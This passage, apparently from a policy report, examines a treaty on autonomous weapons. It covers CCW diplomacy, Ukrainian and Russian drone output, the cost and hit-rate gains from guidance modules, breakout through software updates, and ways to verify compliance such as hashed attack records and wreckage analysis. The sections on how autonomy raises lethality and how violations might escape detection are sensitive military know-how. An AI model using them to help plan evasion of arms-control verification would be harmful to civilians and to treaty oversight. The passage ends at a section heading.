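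Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. When a CCW review conference failed to agree on negotiations in November 2006, Norway invited interested governments to Oslo. Forty-six of them committed in February 2007 to completing a treaty by the end of the following year, and 107 states adopted one in Dublin in May 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel stayed away, but American interests still influenced the text through allies that took part, which obtained a clause that lets a party's forces fight alongside those of a country that still uses cluster munitions.

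Supporters of a strong treaty can also use a veto. In 2011 the United States and other major holders of cluster munitions supported a weaker CCW protocol that would have restricted the weapons. About 50 states objected because they thought it would legitimise weapons that most of them had already agreed to ban, and the proposal failed. States that join a strict treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise have to choose between accepting a weak protocol that covers Russia and the United States and rejecting it, which would leave those countries with no specific rules.

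Some governments are already thinking about leaving the CCW talks on autonomous weapons. Belgium warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW. Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the mine and cluster munition treaties. Negotiators outside the CCW could restore the limits on manufacture and stockpiling that were dropped in September, and add numerical limits on search time and area. They could also provide for inspectors, which Russia and Turkey would almost certainly veto in Geneva.

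Most possessor states would probably stay out of a separate treaty. Russia, which has a veto in the convention, told the September meeting that discussing autonomous weapons in other forums would be "counterproductive". But South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, also advised against moving the talks. South Korea wanted all the major states involved so that any rules would be practical. A separate treaty might set clear, strict rules that have no direct legal effect on the drones used in Ukraine.

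States can pursue both routes. The United States, Russia, China and India all accepted the amended CCW protocol on mines but stayed out of the Ottawa treaty, so they follow weaker rules while other states follow a complete ban. A similar arrangement for autonomous weapons would need two sets of negotiations, and small foreign ministries may not have the staff for both. It would also allow Russia to present the weaker rules as the international standard. Still, governments that want a ban could start writing one before 2028, and some reluctant states might become more flexible in Geneva if they saw that a treaty could be drafted without them.

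## Mass production and the arithmetic of attrition

A ban would have to bind armies that build drones by the million. A low estimate for Ukraine is 5 million drones in 2026, or almost 14,000 a day. At that scale, a guidance module that costs less than $100 can save an army more than a billion dollars a year, and an army that gave it up would probably lose more soldiers as well. How much an army would lose by complying depends on which kind of autonomy the treaty forbids.

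### How many drones there are

Almost all the production figures come from governments at war, which have reasons to exaggerate. Kyiv wants its allies to see Ukrainian factories as a good investment and to worry about Russian ones. At a NATO conference, deputy defence minister Serhiy Boev announced a plan to build 7 million drones in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*, which also gives totals for earlier years. OSW's *Game of drones*, an analysis by a research institute in Warsaw, gives the same total for 2024. The figures for Russia come from the Ukrainian General Staff, which RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026) quotes. The highest claim is President Zelensky's, which Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026) reported in July.

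| Country and period | Drones | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2023 | 0.8 million | Euromaidan Press |
| Ukraine, 2024 | 2.2 million | Euromaidan Press; OSW |
| Ukraine, 2025 | At least 4 million | Euromaidan Press |
| Ukraine, July 2026 | A claimed rate of 10 million a year | Zelensky, in Struck-Feshchenko |
| Russia, 2025 | About 4 million FPV drones | Ukrainian General Staff, in RBC-Ukraine |
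| Russia, 2026 | A reported plan for over 7 million FPV drones | Ukrainian General Staff, in RBC-Ukraine |
| United States, yearly | About 100,000 combat drones | Bloomberg, in Euromaidan Press |

Zelensky's figure of 10 million drones is probably too high for actual output. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, by former Pentagon officials Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, estimates that Ukraine is on track to make 5 to 6 million in 2026. Zelensky may have meant what factories could make with enough funding. In January, *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) claimed that the country could make more than 8 million FPV drones a year. *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help* (Korshak, 2026) quotes a defence official who thought Ukraine could make 20 million with allied money.

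More recent data show fast growth but don't establish the total. The defence ministry said in October that deliveries to its purchasing agency had reached almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025 (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). The headline describes this as growth in production, but military units and charities also buy drones, so some of the increase may come from orders that used to go through them.

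Sources also count different things. OSW expected Ukraine to make more than 4.5 million drones in 2025, including over 2 million FPV drones. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study by Molloy, gives 4.5 million for FPV drones alone. Long-range drones are much rarer. Zelensky said in August that Ukraine averaged 300 a day and aimed for 1,000 (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia*, 2026). He also said internal Russian documents showed planned 2027 spending on jet drones and loitering munitions. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) puts that spending at $12 billion.

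The United States is far behind both. The Pentagon had ordered 22,320 drones through its "drone dominance" programme by mid-2026 and received fewer than 3,000, according to Horowitz and colleagues. China does not publish its military output, but its exports suggest what its factories could supply in a war. By OSW's count, Ukraine imported nearly 600,000 light drones from China in 2024, about six times the number of combat drones the United States makes in a year. Most were camera drones, which soldiers use for scouting or dropping small explosives.

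### Pilots and radio channels

In 2025, many Ukrainian brigades ran short of drones before they ran short of pilots. OSW estimated that a brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month but needed about 2,500. As factories make up the shortfall, the number of pilots and available radio channels becomes the limit.

A remotely controlled strike takes three to six people, so an attack with a hundred drones at once would take 300 to 600. Russia plans to expand its drone force to 101,000 people, RBC-Ukraine reports, citing Ukraine's commander-in-chief. If all of them served in crews of that size, they would form roughly 17,000 to 34,000 crews, and each crew would need to fly about one drone a day or fewer to use Russia's output of 7 million a year. Russia could therefore find enough people to fly all its drones over a year, but it would have much more trouble putting thousands in the air during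 the one hour when an armoured column breaks through.

Machines can replace infantry even when people control them remotely. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no foot soldiers. People operated all the machines from a distance, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers.

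Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) recalls that as many as a dozen teams competed for a handful of frequencies, and that a team sometimes waited half an hour for a free one. If a stretch of front had five channels and each flight occupied one for ten minutes, at most 30 drones could fly in an hour, even with a thousand in the depot. If a fifth of those 30 hit their targets, there would be six hits an hour.

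Terminal guidance helps with jamming and poor aim, and could raise the number of hits from 6 to 18 if it tripled the hit rate. The number of flights would stay at 30, because the pilot needs the channel until the software has locked onto the target. Only target selection by software removes the limit on simultaneous attacks, because drones that find their own targets need no channel. The number in the air would then depend mainly on how fast soldiers could launch them.

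That limit has loosened somewhat since Jajcay's service. Molloy reports that FPV drones used two main radio bands in 2023 and have since spread across frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, with digital links that hop between them. Skilled pilots are also less scarce, because guidance software does the hardest part of the flight. A basic Ukrainian pilot course takes about five weeks, and most of the pilots Jajcay met had learned on the job instead. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

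### Hit rates with and without guidance

Nobody has published a controlled comparison of the same drones with and without terminal guidance. The most careful public record of unguided drones is Jajcay's log of his team's flights. The drone reached its intended target and exploded in 43% of flights, and enemy jamming brought down another 31%. When Jajcay also counted missions that the team declined because of weather, faults or interference, the success rate fell to 20–30%.

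The figures most favourable to guidance come from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from around 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%, and that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. Several interviewees from different organisations agreed on these numbers, but they were estimates, and some of CSIS's interviewees make the equipment. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, although the midpoints of its ranges, 15% and 75%, imply a fivefold one.

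The Fourth Law, which makes the guidance module on the Lupynis drone, claims less. Its chief executive said the module made strikes two to four times as effective and raised the cost by 10% (Hubina, 2025, *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones*). Defence Matters points out that no independent test data support the claim. *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* (Velhan) describes a trial in which all of the first ten launches hit. This is encouraging, but a drone that hits 75% of the time would also hit on all ten launches in about one of every 18 such trials.

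Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that Ukrainian drones carried out 819,737 strikes in 2025, all confirmed on video, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*. That is about one strike for every five of the 4 million drones made that year. Molloy puts actual use at an average of more than 200,000 drones a month, or about 2.4 million in the year, which gives about one strike for every three drones used. Both ratios suggest that most drones miss or never get the chance to hit, though neither is a true hit rate, because bomber drones can strike more than once and scouting drones don't strike.

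Jajcay's log also allows an estimate of what guidance could add. Enemy jamming did not affect 69% of his team's flights, and 62% of those flights hit. If guidance had defeated every jammer and the affected drones had then hit as often as the others, the overall hit rate would have risen from 43% to 62%, a factor of 1.4. The real gain would probably be larger, because guidance also corrects pilots' mistakes and keeps a drone on course when a hill blocks the signal. An increase from 0.2 to 0.6 is thus plausible for an average crew under heavy jamming, but too large for a good crew.

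### What a hit costs

The cost per hit is the price of a drone divided by its hit rate. Jajcay puts the material for one flight at about $500, so at a hit rate of 20%, each hit costs about $2,500. The Fourth Law's guidance modules were selling for around $70 in late 2025, according to DroneXL (2026), and CSIS gives a range of $50 to $100. Adding a $70 module raises the price of the drone to about $570, or about $950 per hit if the hit rate is 60%. The module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate from 20% to 23%.

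Finished drones can cost less than this. Hubina puts the price of a Vyriy-10 drone with the module at 18,500 hryvnias, about $450 at the time.

Dividing by the hit rate also gives the number of drones an army needs. To score 1,000 hits, it must launch 5,000 drones at a hit rate of 0.2 but only about 1,670 at 0.6, so the side without guidance needs three times as many. The same calculation applies to any weapon that is destroyed in its own attack, because it is used up like ammunition.

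But a hit is not always worth its cost. Jajcay found that most of his team's flights went to targets that a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone had already struck, and a mortar shell costs less than $100. Small Wars Journal (2026), in explaining why the US Marine Corps bought loitering munitions that cost much more than FPV drones, argues that an army should compare more than price. An army that gave up autonomy could therefore make up some of the loss with mortars and artillery if it had enough shells. Ukraine often did not, which is one reason it turned to drones.

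### Weapons that survive to fire again

A numerical advantage matters more when weapons survive their own attacks. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, described this mathematically in 1914. Suppose side A has A weapons and side B has B. Each weapon on side A destroys *a* enemy weapons per minute, and each weapon on side B destroys *b*. In one minute, side A loses *b*B weapons and side B loses *a*A.

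The two sides are evenly matched if both lose the same fraction of their force each minute:

*b*B / A = *a*A / B, and so *a*A² = *b*B².

The strength of a force thus grows with the square of its numbers but only in proportion to the quality of its weapons, hence the name "square law". If both sides fire equally often, *a*/*b* is the ratio of their hit rates. If side A's hit rate is 0.6 and side B's is 0.2, the ratio is 3, and side B needs √3, or about 1.7, times as many weapons to match side A.

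A side whose weapons hit a third as often as its opponent's needs 1.7 times as many to match it, not three times as many, because each extra weapon adds to the side's fire and also makes each loss a smaller share of its force. If A and B are the numbers of weapons on the two sides and *a* and *b* are their hit rates, then *a*A² and *b*B² fall at the same rate, 2*ab*AB, so the difference between them stays constant throughout the fight. This means that if 1,000 weapons with a hit rate of 0.6 fight 1,000 with a rate of 0.2 to the end, the better side destroys all its opponents and has about 816 weapons left.

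The answer depends a good deal on which estimate of the gain from guidance is right.

| Gain in hit rate | Basis | Expendable drones the other side needs | Reusable weapons the other side needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | Jajcay's log, if guidance defeats only enemy jamming | 1.4 times as many | 1.2 times as many |
| 3 times | An increase from 0.2 to 0.6 | 3 times as many | 1.7 times as many |
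| 5 times | The middle of the ranges in CSIS | 5 times as many | 2.2 times as many |

Simple division fits FPV drones, which rarely fight each other and don't come back. The square law fits heavy bomber drones, armed ground robots and, to some extent, drone crews. Crews hunt each other. Ukraine's reward scheme for confirmed hits gives units 25 points for killing or wounding a Russian drone operator and 12 for killing an infantryman, according to Kyiv Post. In a duel between crews, the side with a third of the other's hit rate would need 1.7 times as many crews to stay even, and would still use three times as many drones for each enemy crew it destroyed.

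Lanchester also assumed that every weapon can always find a target and aim at it. That is often false on a front where both sides hide in cellars and under trees, so the square law is less useful than simple division for most of the drone war in Ukraine.

### What weakens the case for autonomy

Interceptors, which are drones or missiles that bring down other drones, work against both guided and unguided attackers. If they destroy half of each, hit rates of 0.6 and 0.2 fall to 0.3 and 0.1, and the side without guidance still needs three times as many drones. Whether interception pays depends on the attacker's price. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine says that interceptor drones succeed in over 60% of missions, and Molloy gives prices of $1,000 to $5,000. At $2,000 each and a 60% success rate, bringing down one drone costs about $3,300. That is much less than the price of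 a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities, which Molloy puts at $35,000, but much more than the price of a $500 FPV drone. Jamming is the cheap defence against FPV drones, but guidance makes it much less effective.

For long-range drones, getting past the defences can matter more than guidance. Ukraine brought down 92% of Russia's Shahed-type drones in May 2026, according to Molloy, and 55% of its jet-powered drones by late September, according to Zoria. On these figures, 8% of the Shahed-type drones and 45% of the jet-powered ones would get through, so a jet engine improves a drone's chances more than fivefold. However, the figures come from different months and from one side in the war. When Russia defends a target well, about 10% of Ukrainian drones reach it, according to a Royal United Services Institute study that Militarnyi summarises in *Around 10%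 of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*.

Fibre-optic drones are a stronger objection to the claim that jamming makes autonomy necessary, because jamming does not stop them and a person stays in control. In mid-2025, Jajcay put the price of one with 10 kilometres of cable at about twice that of a radio-controlled drone. If it cost $1,000 and also hit 60% of the time, the cost per hit would be about $1,670, compared with $950 for a drone with terminal guidance and $2,500 for an unguided one. Their range has also grown. In January 2026 they typically flew 15 to 25 kilometres, and Molloy cites later reports of 40 to 50.

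Russia has used fibre-optic drones more than Ukraine has. They made up 30 to 50% of the FPV drones in some Russian units and about 15% in Ukraine's forces, according to an analyst quoted by Euromaidan Press. They also free radio channels for other crews. But each one still needs a pilot, and its cable can catch on trees. Molloy was told that in the forests of Russia's Kursk region, the drones had to fly so slowly that soldiers shot them down with shotguns. Fibre-optic drones therefore weaken the case for autonomy based on jamming more than the case based on pilot numbers.

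Decoys weaken the case for drones that choose their own targets. If an army places two inflatable tanks beside every real one and the software cannot tell them apart, only a third of the drones that hit something will hit a real tank. A hit rate of 0.6 then falls to 0.2, which erases the advantage over an unguided drone. A pilot who recognises the decoys and then hands over to terminal guidance keeps the hit rate at 0.6. CSIS reports that recognition software can sometimes identify decoys that fool people, but that developers must keep retraining it as the enemy invents new ones.

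Shortages of parts, by contrast, make guidance more attractive, though they also give exporting countries some leverage. An army that cannot get enough motors cannot triple its output to make up for a low hit rate, so its best option is to make each drone count. Ukrainian firms make only a quarter of the flight controllers for the country's FPV drones and 14% of the electric motors, according to Euromaidan Press. Horowitz and colleagues give a more favourable picture, in which the share of drones relying on Chinese components fell from nearly all in the first year of the war to around 38% by 2025.

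Some failures are unrelated to guidance. About a quarter of the drones that Jajcay's team received had faults that kept them on the ground, and in about 10% of flights the drone hit its target but the warhead did not explode. Rain, fog and wind also prevented flights. Better assembly would fix some of these failures without raising any question about human control.

### The price of restraint

Suppose FPV drones had carried out all of Ukraine's roughly 820,000 strikes in 2025. At a hit rate of 0.2, the strikes would have required 4.1 million drones, costing about $2 billion. With a module on each drone and a hit rate of 0.6, they would have required fewer than 1.4 million, costing about $0.8 billion. The difference is over $1.2 billion and 2.7 million flights, each flown by a crew the enemy is trying to kill.

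A lower hit rate puts more soldiers' lives at risk. If a Russian armoured vehicle is approaching a trench and the defenders have time to send three drones, the chance that all three miss is 51% at a hit rate of 0.2 but only 6% at 0.6. A government that asked its soldiers to accept the higher risk would have to be very sure that the other side was accepting it too.

But the September 2026 text would not require this of them, because it does not cover drones whose targets a person has chosen, and the hit rates above come mainly from such drones. An army could accept the text and keep almost all of the gain from terminal guidance. A stricter treaty that also prohibited terminal guidance would eliminate that gain, and Ukraine and Russia would almost certainly reject it.

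Under the narrower definition, a state that gave up autonomous weapons would lose only what target selection by software adds, which is the ability to attack with more drones at once and to attack where jamming is too strong for a pilot to lock onto a target. These advantages could be large in a major offensive, but the decoy example shows that they could also be small. They cannot yet be measured because nobody has published combat hit rates for drones that search for their own targets.

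Ukraine's conduct suggests that a country can limit the autonomy of its weapons to some extent and still fight effectively. According to DroneXL, Ukraine has kept people in charge of choosing targets for its deep strikes because those drones spend hours over areas where civilians live. Its drones have still done serious damage. David Axe, a military journalist, writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) that fixed-wing drones with AI targeting began "relentlessly striking" Russian supply convoys in the spring of 2026. But Ukraine has tested drones that select targets themselves, so its restraint may not last if jamming gets worse.

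### Breakout by software update

Terminal guidance, which steers a drone over the last stretch of its flight, is spreading the hardware that a forbidden weapon would need. According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about one in 200 of the drones it made that year. DroneXL reports that terminal guidance was standard practice across Ukraine's FPV fleet by October 2025. That need not mean every drone has a module, but Axe also describes large-scale use on FPV drones from 2025. To turn these drones into autonomous weapons, an army would mainly need software that chooses the target.

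Companies have been working on that software openly. The Fourth Law told CSIS that its five-step plan for full autonomy has automatic targeting as the third step, and that its recognition network already ran on very cheap hardware. Another Ukrainian company, ZIR System, makes a module that detects infantry, cars, trucks and tanks by itself and locks onto them from a kilometre away. The company says it aims to make a drone that can fly, detect and attack without help.

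Breakout, a rapid move from compliance to large-scale use, could then take days. Suppose a state has a million drones with suitable modules, and a technician needs five minutes to load new software onto each by cable. A thousand technicians working eight hours a day would finish in about ten and a half days. Factories making 14,000 drones a day would need more than ten weeks to build a million. If the existing drones had no modules, breakout would take longer. CSIS found that adapting ZIR's kit to a new type of drone could take from several weeks to a month before mass installation could begin.

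Loading the software onto drones takes less time than making it work well. The Institute for the Study of War noted in 2025 that people have to modify or retrain it for unfamiliar surroundings, and DroneXL regards the gap between terminal guidance and autonomous search as much more than an engineering detail. A careful army would want to test such an update for months before trusting it near its own troops. An army that cared little about hitting the wrong people could send the drones well behind enemy lines and accept the errors.

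Old stocks would also lose some value in a long peace. Officers and engineers told Molloy that drone technology and tactics in Ukraine change from week to week, so a million drones built in 2026 might be easy to jam or shoot down by 2030. A state that wanted a dependable breakout option would have to keep its factories running and its software current.

Other states would have very little warning. They could shorten the violator's advantage by updating their own drones just as fast, but only if they had the software ready. Each party would therefore have good reason to write and test the forbidden program in advance, which the September text does not prohibit.

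## How a violation could be detected

An army could pass an inspection and then make its drones autonomous within days by loading new software. Most proposals for verifying a ban therefore concentrate on past attacks. Investigators could check sealed records of who ordered each attack, or examine drones recovered from the battlefield. These methods would probably expose the use of thousands of autonomous weapons, but could easily miss a few dozen attacks.

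### Why inspection before use fails

Arms control inspectors usually look for physical differences. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they measured neutrons to tell a prohibited Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside (Fujimoto and Benz, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026). No instrument can detect autonomy this way, because it may be only a software setting.

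Inspectors would have to read the software. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains why this is so hard. Even the engineers cannot decipher the programs that machine learning produces. The programs leave no visible trace when they run, and armies keep them secret to protect their advantage. Even a state that opened its code to inspectors would prove little, because it could load a different version as soon as they left.

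Mittelsteadt proposes a narrower inspection to get around the secrecy. Inspectors would see only the part of the drone that releases the weapon and trace where its commands come from. If an order to fire can come only from a human operator, inspectors don't need to know how the drone navigates. This could work for a large drone that carries missiles. But an FPV drone attacks by flying into its target, so inspectors would need to see the guidance program, which its owner most wants to hide.

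Inspectors could also open the drone and look for a chip designed for AI. Mittelsteadt recommends this only as a first check, since small drones may be able to run AI on an ordinary processor. Finding the chip would not prove a violation either, because a drone whose pilot chooses every target may use the same kind of chip for terminal guidance.

Mittelsteadt suggests hashing software to find out whether it has changed since an inspection. A hash is a short code that a mathematical function calculates from a file. The 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis, for example, produce a hash of 64 characters. Changing one letter would give a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the text. An inspector could therefore keep the hash of an approved program, without holding a copy of the program, and compare it with a new hash a year later. But drone technology in Ukraine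 changes from week to week, so almost every comparison would show a change, and the inspector could not tell from the hash whether the new version chose its own targets.

A sensor attached to the drone could continuously check for changes by measuring the faint radiation its processor gives off as it runs. In research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. But jammers on a battlefield might interfere with the sensor, and an army would have to fit one to every drone.

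A ban on all armed drones would avoid the problem of checking their software, since inspectors can see bomb bays and guns. The physicist Jürgen Altmann, in *Verification Is Possible* (2024), considers it too late for such a ban because about 40 countries already had armed drones. The physicist Mark Gubrud, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014), suggests having states prove instead that a person ordered a particular attack. A state may be able to show this, although it cannot show that none of its drones contains a forbidden program.

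### A sealed record of every attack

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a treaty that would require an accountable person to order every attack by an uncrewed weapon, except in defence against incoming missiles and shells. An international treaty body would check the records of these attacks. Altmann restated the method in 2024.

1. Recording the order. The control station stores the video and data that the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander. The recording runs from just before the operator selects the target until just after the order to attack. The army keeps it.
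2. Sealing the record. A device at the control station computes a hash of the record and adds the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software are public.
3. Linking the weapon to the order. A similar box on the weapon notes the time when the weapon fires. It also receives the hash from the control station over the radio link and stores it, which shows that the two were in contact.
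4. Lodging the hashes. Inspectors collect them from both boxes during regular visits, or the army sends them over a secure channel. A leak would give the enemy nothing useful, since nobody can reconstruct a record from its hash.
5. Disclosure. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the treaty body asks for the full records of some attacks. It picks them at random or because someone has raised doubts. It then computes each hash again and compares it with the one it holds.

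Suppose an operator orders a drone to fire a missile at 14:03:10. The weapon's recording box should show a launch just after that, at 14:03:11 for example. If it shows 14:03:08, the order cannot have caused the launch. If the army later replaces the video, the new video's hash will not match the original.

A successful check proves that nobody altered the record after it was sealed, that the weapon was in contact with that control station, and that the order came before the shot. It doesn't prove that the record was accurate when it was sealed. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove which person gave a command. They suggest making the weapon require physical keys, which operators and commanders would have to guard, but one soldier could lend a key to another. A hash also can't show that the operator exercised judgement, although the video would reveal if someone approved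 every target within a second.

The scheme best fits a drone that fires a missile and returns. An FPV drone usually blows up, which would destroy its box. For such weapons, Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station compute both hashes. The treaty body would then have no separate device on the weapon to compare with the army's own records. If a jammer cut the link 500 metres from the target, the record would show which vehicle the pilot locked onto but not what the drone hit. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for these weapons, which make up most of the drones in Ukraine, still need work.

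Neither the cost nor the amount of data should be an obstacle. Ukraine's combat management system, DELTA, logged 200,218 confirmed hits in June 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026). A hash like the one for Genesis takes up 32 bytes, so hashes for all of that month's hits would take up about 6.4 megabytes, roughly the size of one or two photographs.

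Ukraine also checks its records. According to *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026), DELTA holds a video of each result, and a fund under the digital ministry verifies it. Units earn points for verified hits and can exchange them for equipment, which gives soldiers a reason to upload their videos. But the figures cover successful strikes, including those on enemy drones, and a treaty body would also need records of attacks that missed. The Ukrainian government also does all the checking itself.

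In 1990 the American physicist Richard Garwin proposed that NATO and the Soviet Union use cryptographic commitments to declare their conventional forces in Europe, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025). Lodging a hash is one such method, because it commits a state to a document that the other side has not yet seen.

### How many records to check

A treaty body could not watch 200,000 videos a month, but it could learn a lot from a small random sample. If a share *p* of the recorded attacks broke the rule and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is

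1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of attacks broke the rule, each check would have a 99% chance of finding nothing. The chance that 300 checks all find nothing is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so inspectors would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. The total number of attacks hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

| Share of attacks that broke the rule | Violations among 200,000 attacks | Chance of finding one with 300 checks | Chance of finding one with 3,000 checks |
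|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 95% | Over 99% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 20 | 3% | 26% |

Sampling would therefore expose a state that used autonomous weapons as a matter of policy, but probably not one that used them on a few special occasions. If 20 of 200,000 attacks were forbidden, inspectors would have to check about 28,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every violation they look at. If they recognised only half, 300 checks would give a 78% chance, and they would need about 600 to get back to 95%. Inspectors could also wrongly flag lawful attacks. If they did this for 1% of lawful attacks, a sample of 300 with three real violations would also produce about three false findings, so each finding would need a proper investigation before anyone imposed a penalty.

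Random checks are diplomatically easier because no government has to accuse another. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand "challenge inspections" of one another, but none had taken place by 2021 (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025).

Sampling cannot detect an attack that nobody recorded. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes a reported "Terminator mode" test near Chasiv Yar that left no video of the attacks and became public two years later because the manufacturer talked about it.

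Investigators could partly close this gap by starting instead with attacks that outsiders had documented, for example through wreckage or the other side's videos, and asking the attacker for the matching records. If 1% of attacks had no record and outsiders documented 300 attacks, there would again be a 95% chance that at least one of them had no record. This assumes that outsiders notice unrecorded attacks as often as recorded ones, and that they can tell whose drone carried out each attack. If the treaty made a missing record a violation in itself, investigators would no longer have to prove what the drone's software had done.

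### What recovered drones can show

Kallenborn proposes detection methods that, unlike sealed records, don't require the suspected state's cooperation. The first is to examine wreckage. Russia and Ukraine lose huge numbers of drones, and each can collect the other's. A recovered drone may contain flight logs, altitude data, images and video, and specialists can trace where its parts came from.

If a drone has no way to receive commands, Kallenborn considers that strong evidence that it operated autonomously. He thinks the lack of an AI chip would be strong evidence that it did not. The second inference has become less reliable because some Russian guidance systems run on the Raspberry Pi 4, which has no AI chip.

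Russia's V2U drone shows how hard it can be to tell from a weapon's parts whether it operates autonomously. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence announced that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself (Hubina, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, 2025). But operators could also fly it manually over the mobile phone network, using a Ukrainian SIM card, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* nevertheless concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat, partly because Ukrainian analysts found that intercepted V2Us lacked the parts needed for operator control.

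Russia may have built V2Us both with and without the link, so an investigator who has examined one cannot assume that the next is the same. If a drone has a link, the hardware alone will not show whether anyone was using the link during the attack.

Investigators in Zaporizhzhia had more evidence to examine after the petrol station attack of July 2026. Meduza reports that some of the Russian drones failed to explode and were largely intact, and Ukraine had already found similar wreckage with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna. A drone without an antenna could still follow preset coordinates or receive commands through a fibre-optic cable. The recognition code was better evidence than the missing antenna, but Russia may encrypt it next time. Kallenborn warns that military drones may also be designed to self-destruct so that investigators cannot examine them.

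A treaty body would need its own laboratory and a procedure for receiving sealed wreckage, so that Russia could not claim that Ukrainian examiners had planted the incriminating code.

Large-scale use would be hard to hide even if most wreckage were useless as evidence. Suppose the enemy recovers a readable memory from one autonomous drone in a hundred. If a state launched 300, the enemy would have a 95% chance of recovering at least one readable memory. For a test with ten drones, like the one reported near Chasiv Yar, the chance would be only about 10%.

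### What the drones' behaviour can show

Kallenborn and Altmann would also look for behaviour that human pilots could hardly produce. Each sign has at least one innocent explanation.

| Observation | Why it suggests autonomy | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The drone reacts to a new target in a fraction of a second | A person needs time to look and decide, and the radio link adds a delay | A pilot had already chosen the target |
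| More drones attack than the available pilots could fly | Each remotely controlled drone needs someone to steer it | The drones follow preset routes |
| A large group changes its behaviour when something unexpected happens | Drones on preset routes would carry on as before | One person redirects the whole group |

Observers can rarely judge how fast a drone reacted, because they rarely know when the target first came into its view. Counting drones is easier. If 200 attack a sector at once and the attacker has 50 pilots there, at least 150 of the drones have nobody steering them at that moment. Those drones are probably following stored coordinates if they all fly straight to fixed positions, but autonomous target selection becomes much more likely if they split up to chase separate vehicles.

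Terminal guidance makes this count less reliable. A pilot who has locked one drone onto a vehicle can take over the next while the first is still flying, so a small team could put many drones in the air at once and still choose every target. Investigators would need the times of the target locks, which only the attacker's records contain.

### Satellites, intercepted signals and witnesses

Satellites can photograph factories, test ranges and launch sites, but they cannot show which program a drone is running. Intercepted communications are more useful. Kallenborn suggests looking for orders or discussions about using autonomous weapons, and in Zaporizhzhia the absence of control signals was a clue. But a government that has intercepted an order may not want to reveal how, so it could be certain of a violation and still be unable to convince anyone else.

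Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing, which a state could hardly conceal. This argument has been less convincing since the war in Ukraine, because companies now openly test automatic target recognition for terminal guidance, and much of that work would also serve a forbidden weapon. Armies still have to train soldiers, write instructions and organise units before they can use a new weapon on a large scale. Kallenborn counts such preparations among the clues that make an accusation more or less plausible.

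People who survive an attack can describe how a drone circled or searched, but they rarely know whether anyone was steering it, while the engineers and soldiers who prepared the drone do. Gubrud and Altmann want national laws to oblige soldiers and citizens to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. Such a law would probably achieve little in a country that imprisons people for criticising a war. It could matter more in democracies and among employees of foreign suppliers.

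Independent monitors can work without a government's permission. Campaign groups publish a regular report on landmines and cluster munitions, and Gubrud and Altmann describe it as the de facto verification mechanism for the treaties on those weapons. They propose a similar monitor for autonomous weapons. Kallenborn points to Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that already identifies drone components and traces their origin.

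A list of a drone's components is better evidence of who supplied them than of how the drone chose its target. CSIS analysed 705 components relevant to AI in Russian uncrewed systems and found that more than half came from companies based in the United States. Many were ordinary commercial electronics, so their presence does not show that the supplier knew about the weapon or that the weapon was autonomous.

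### The dispute over verifiability

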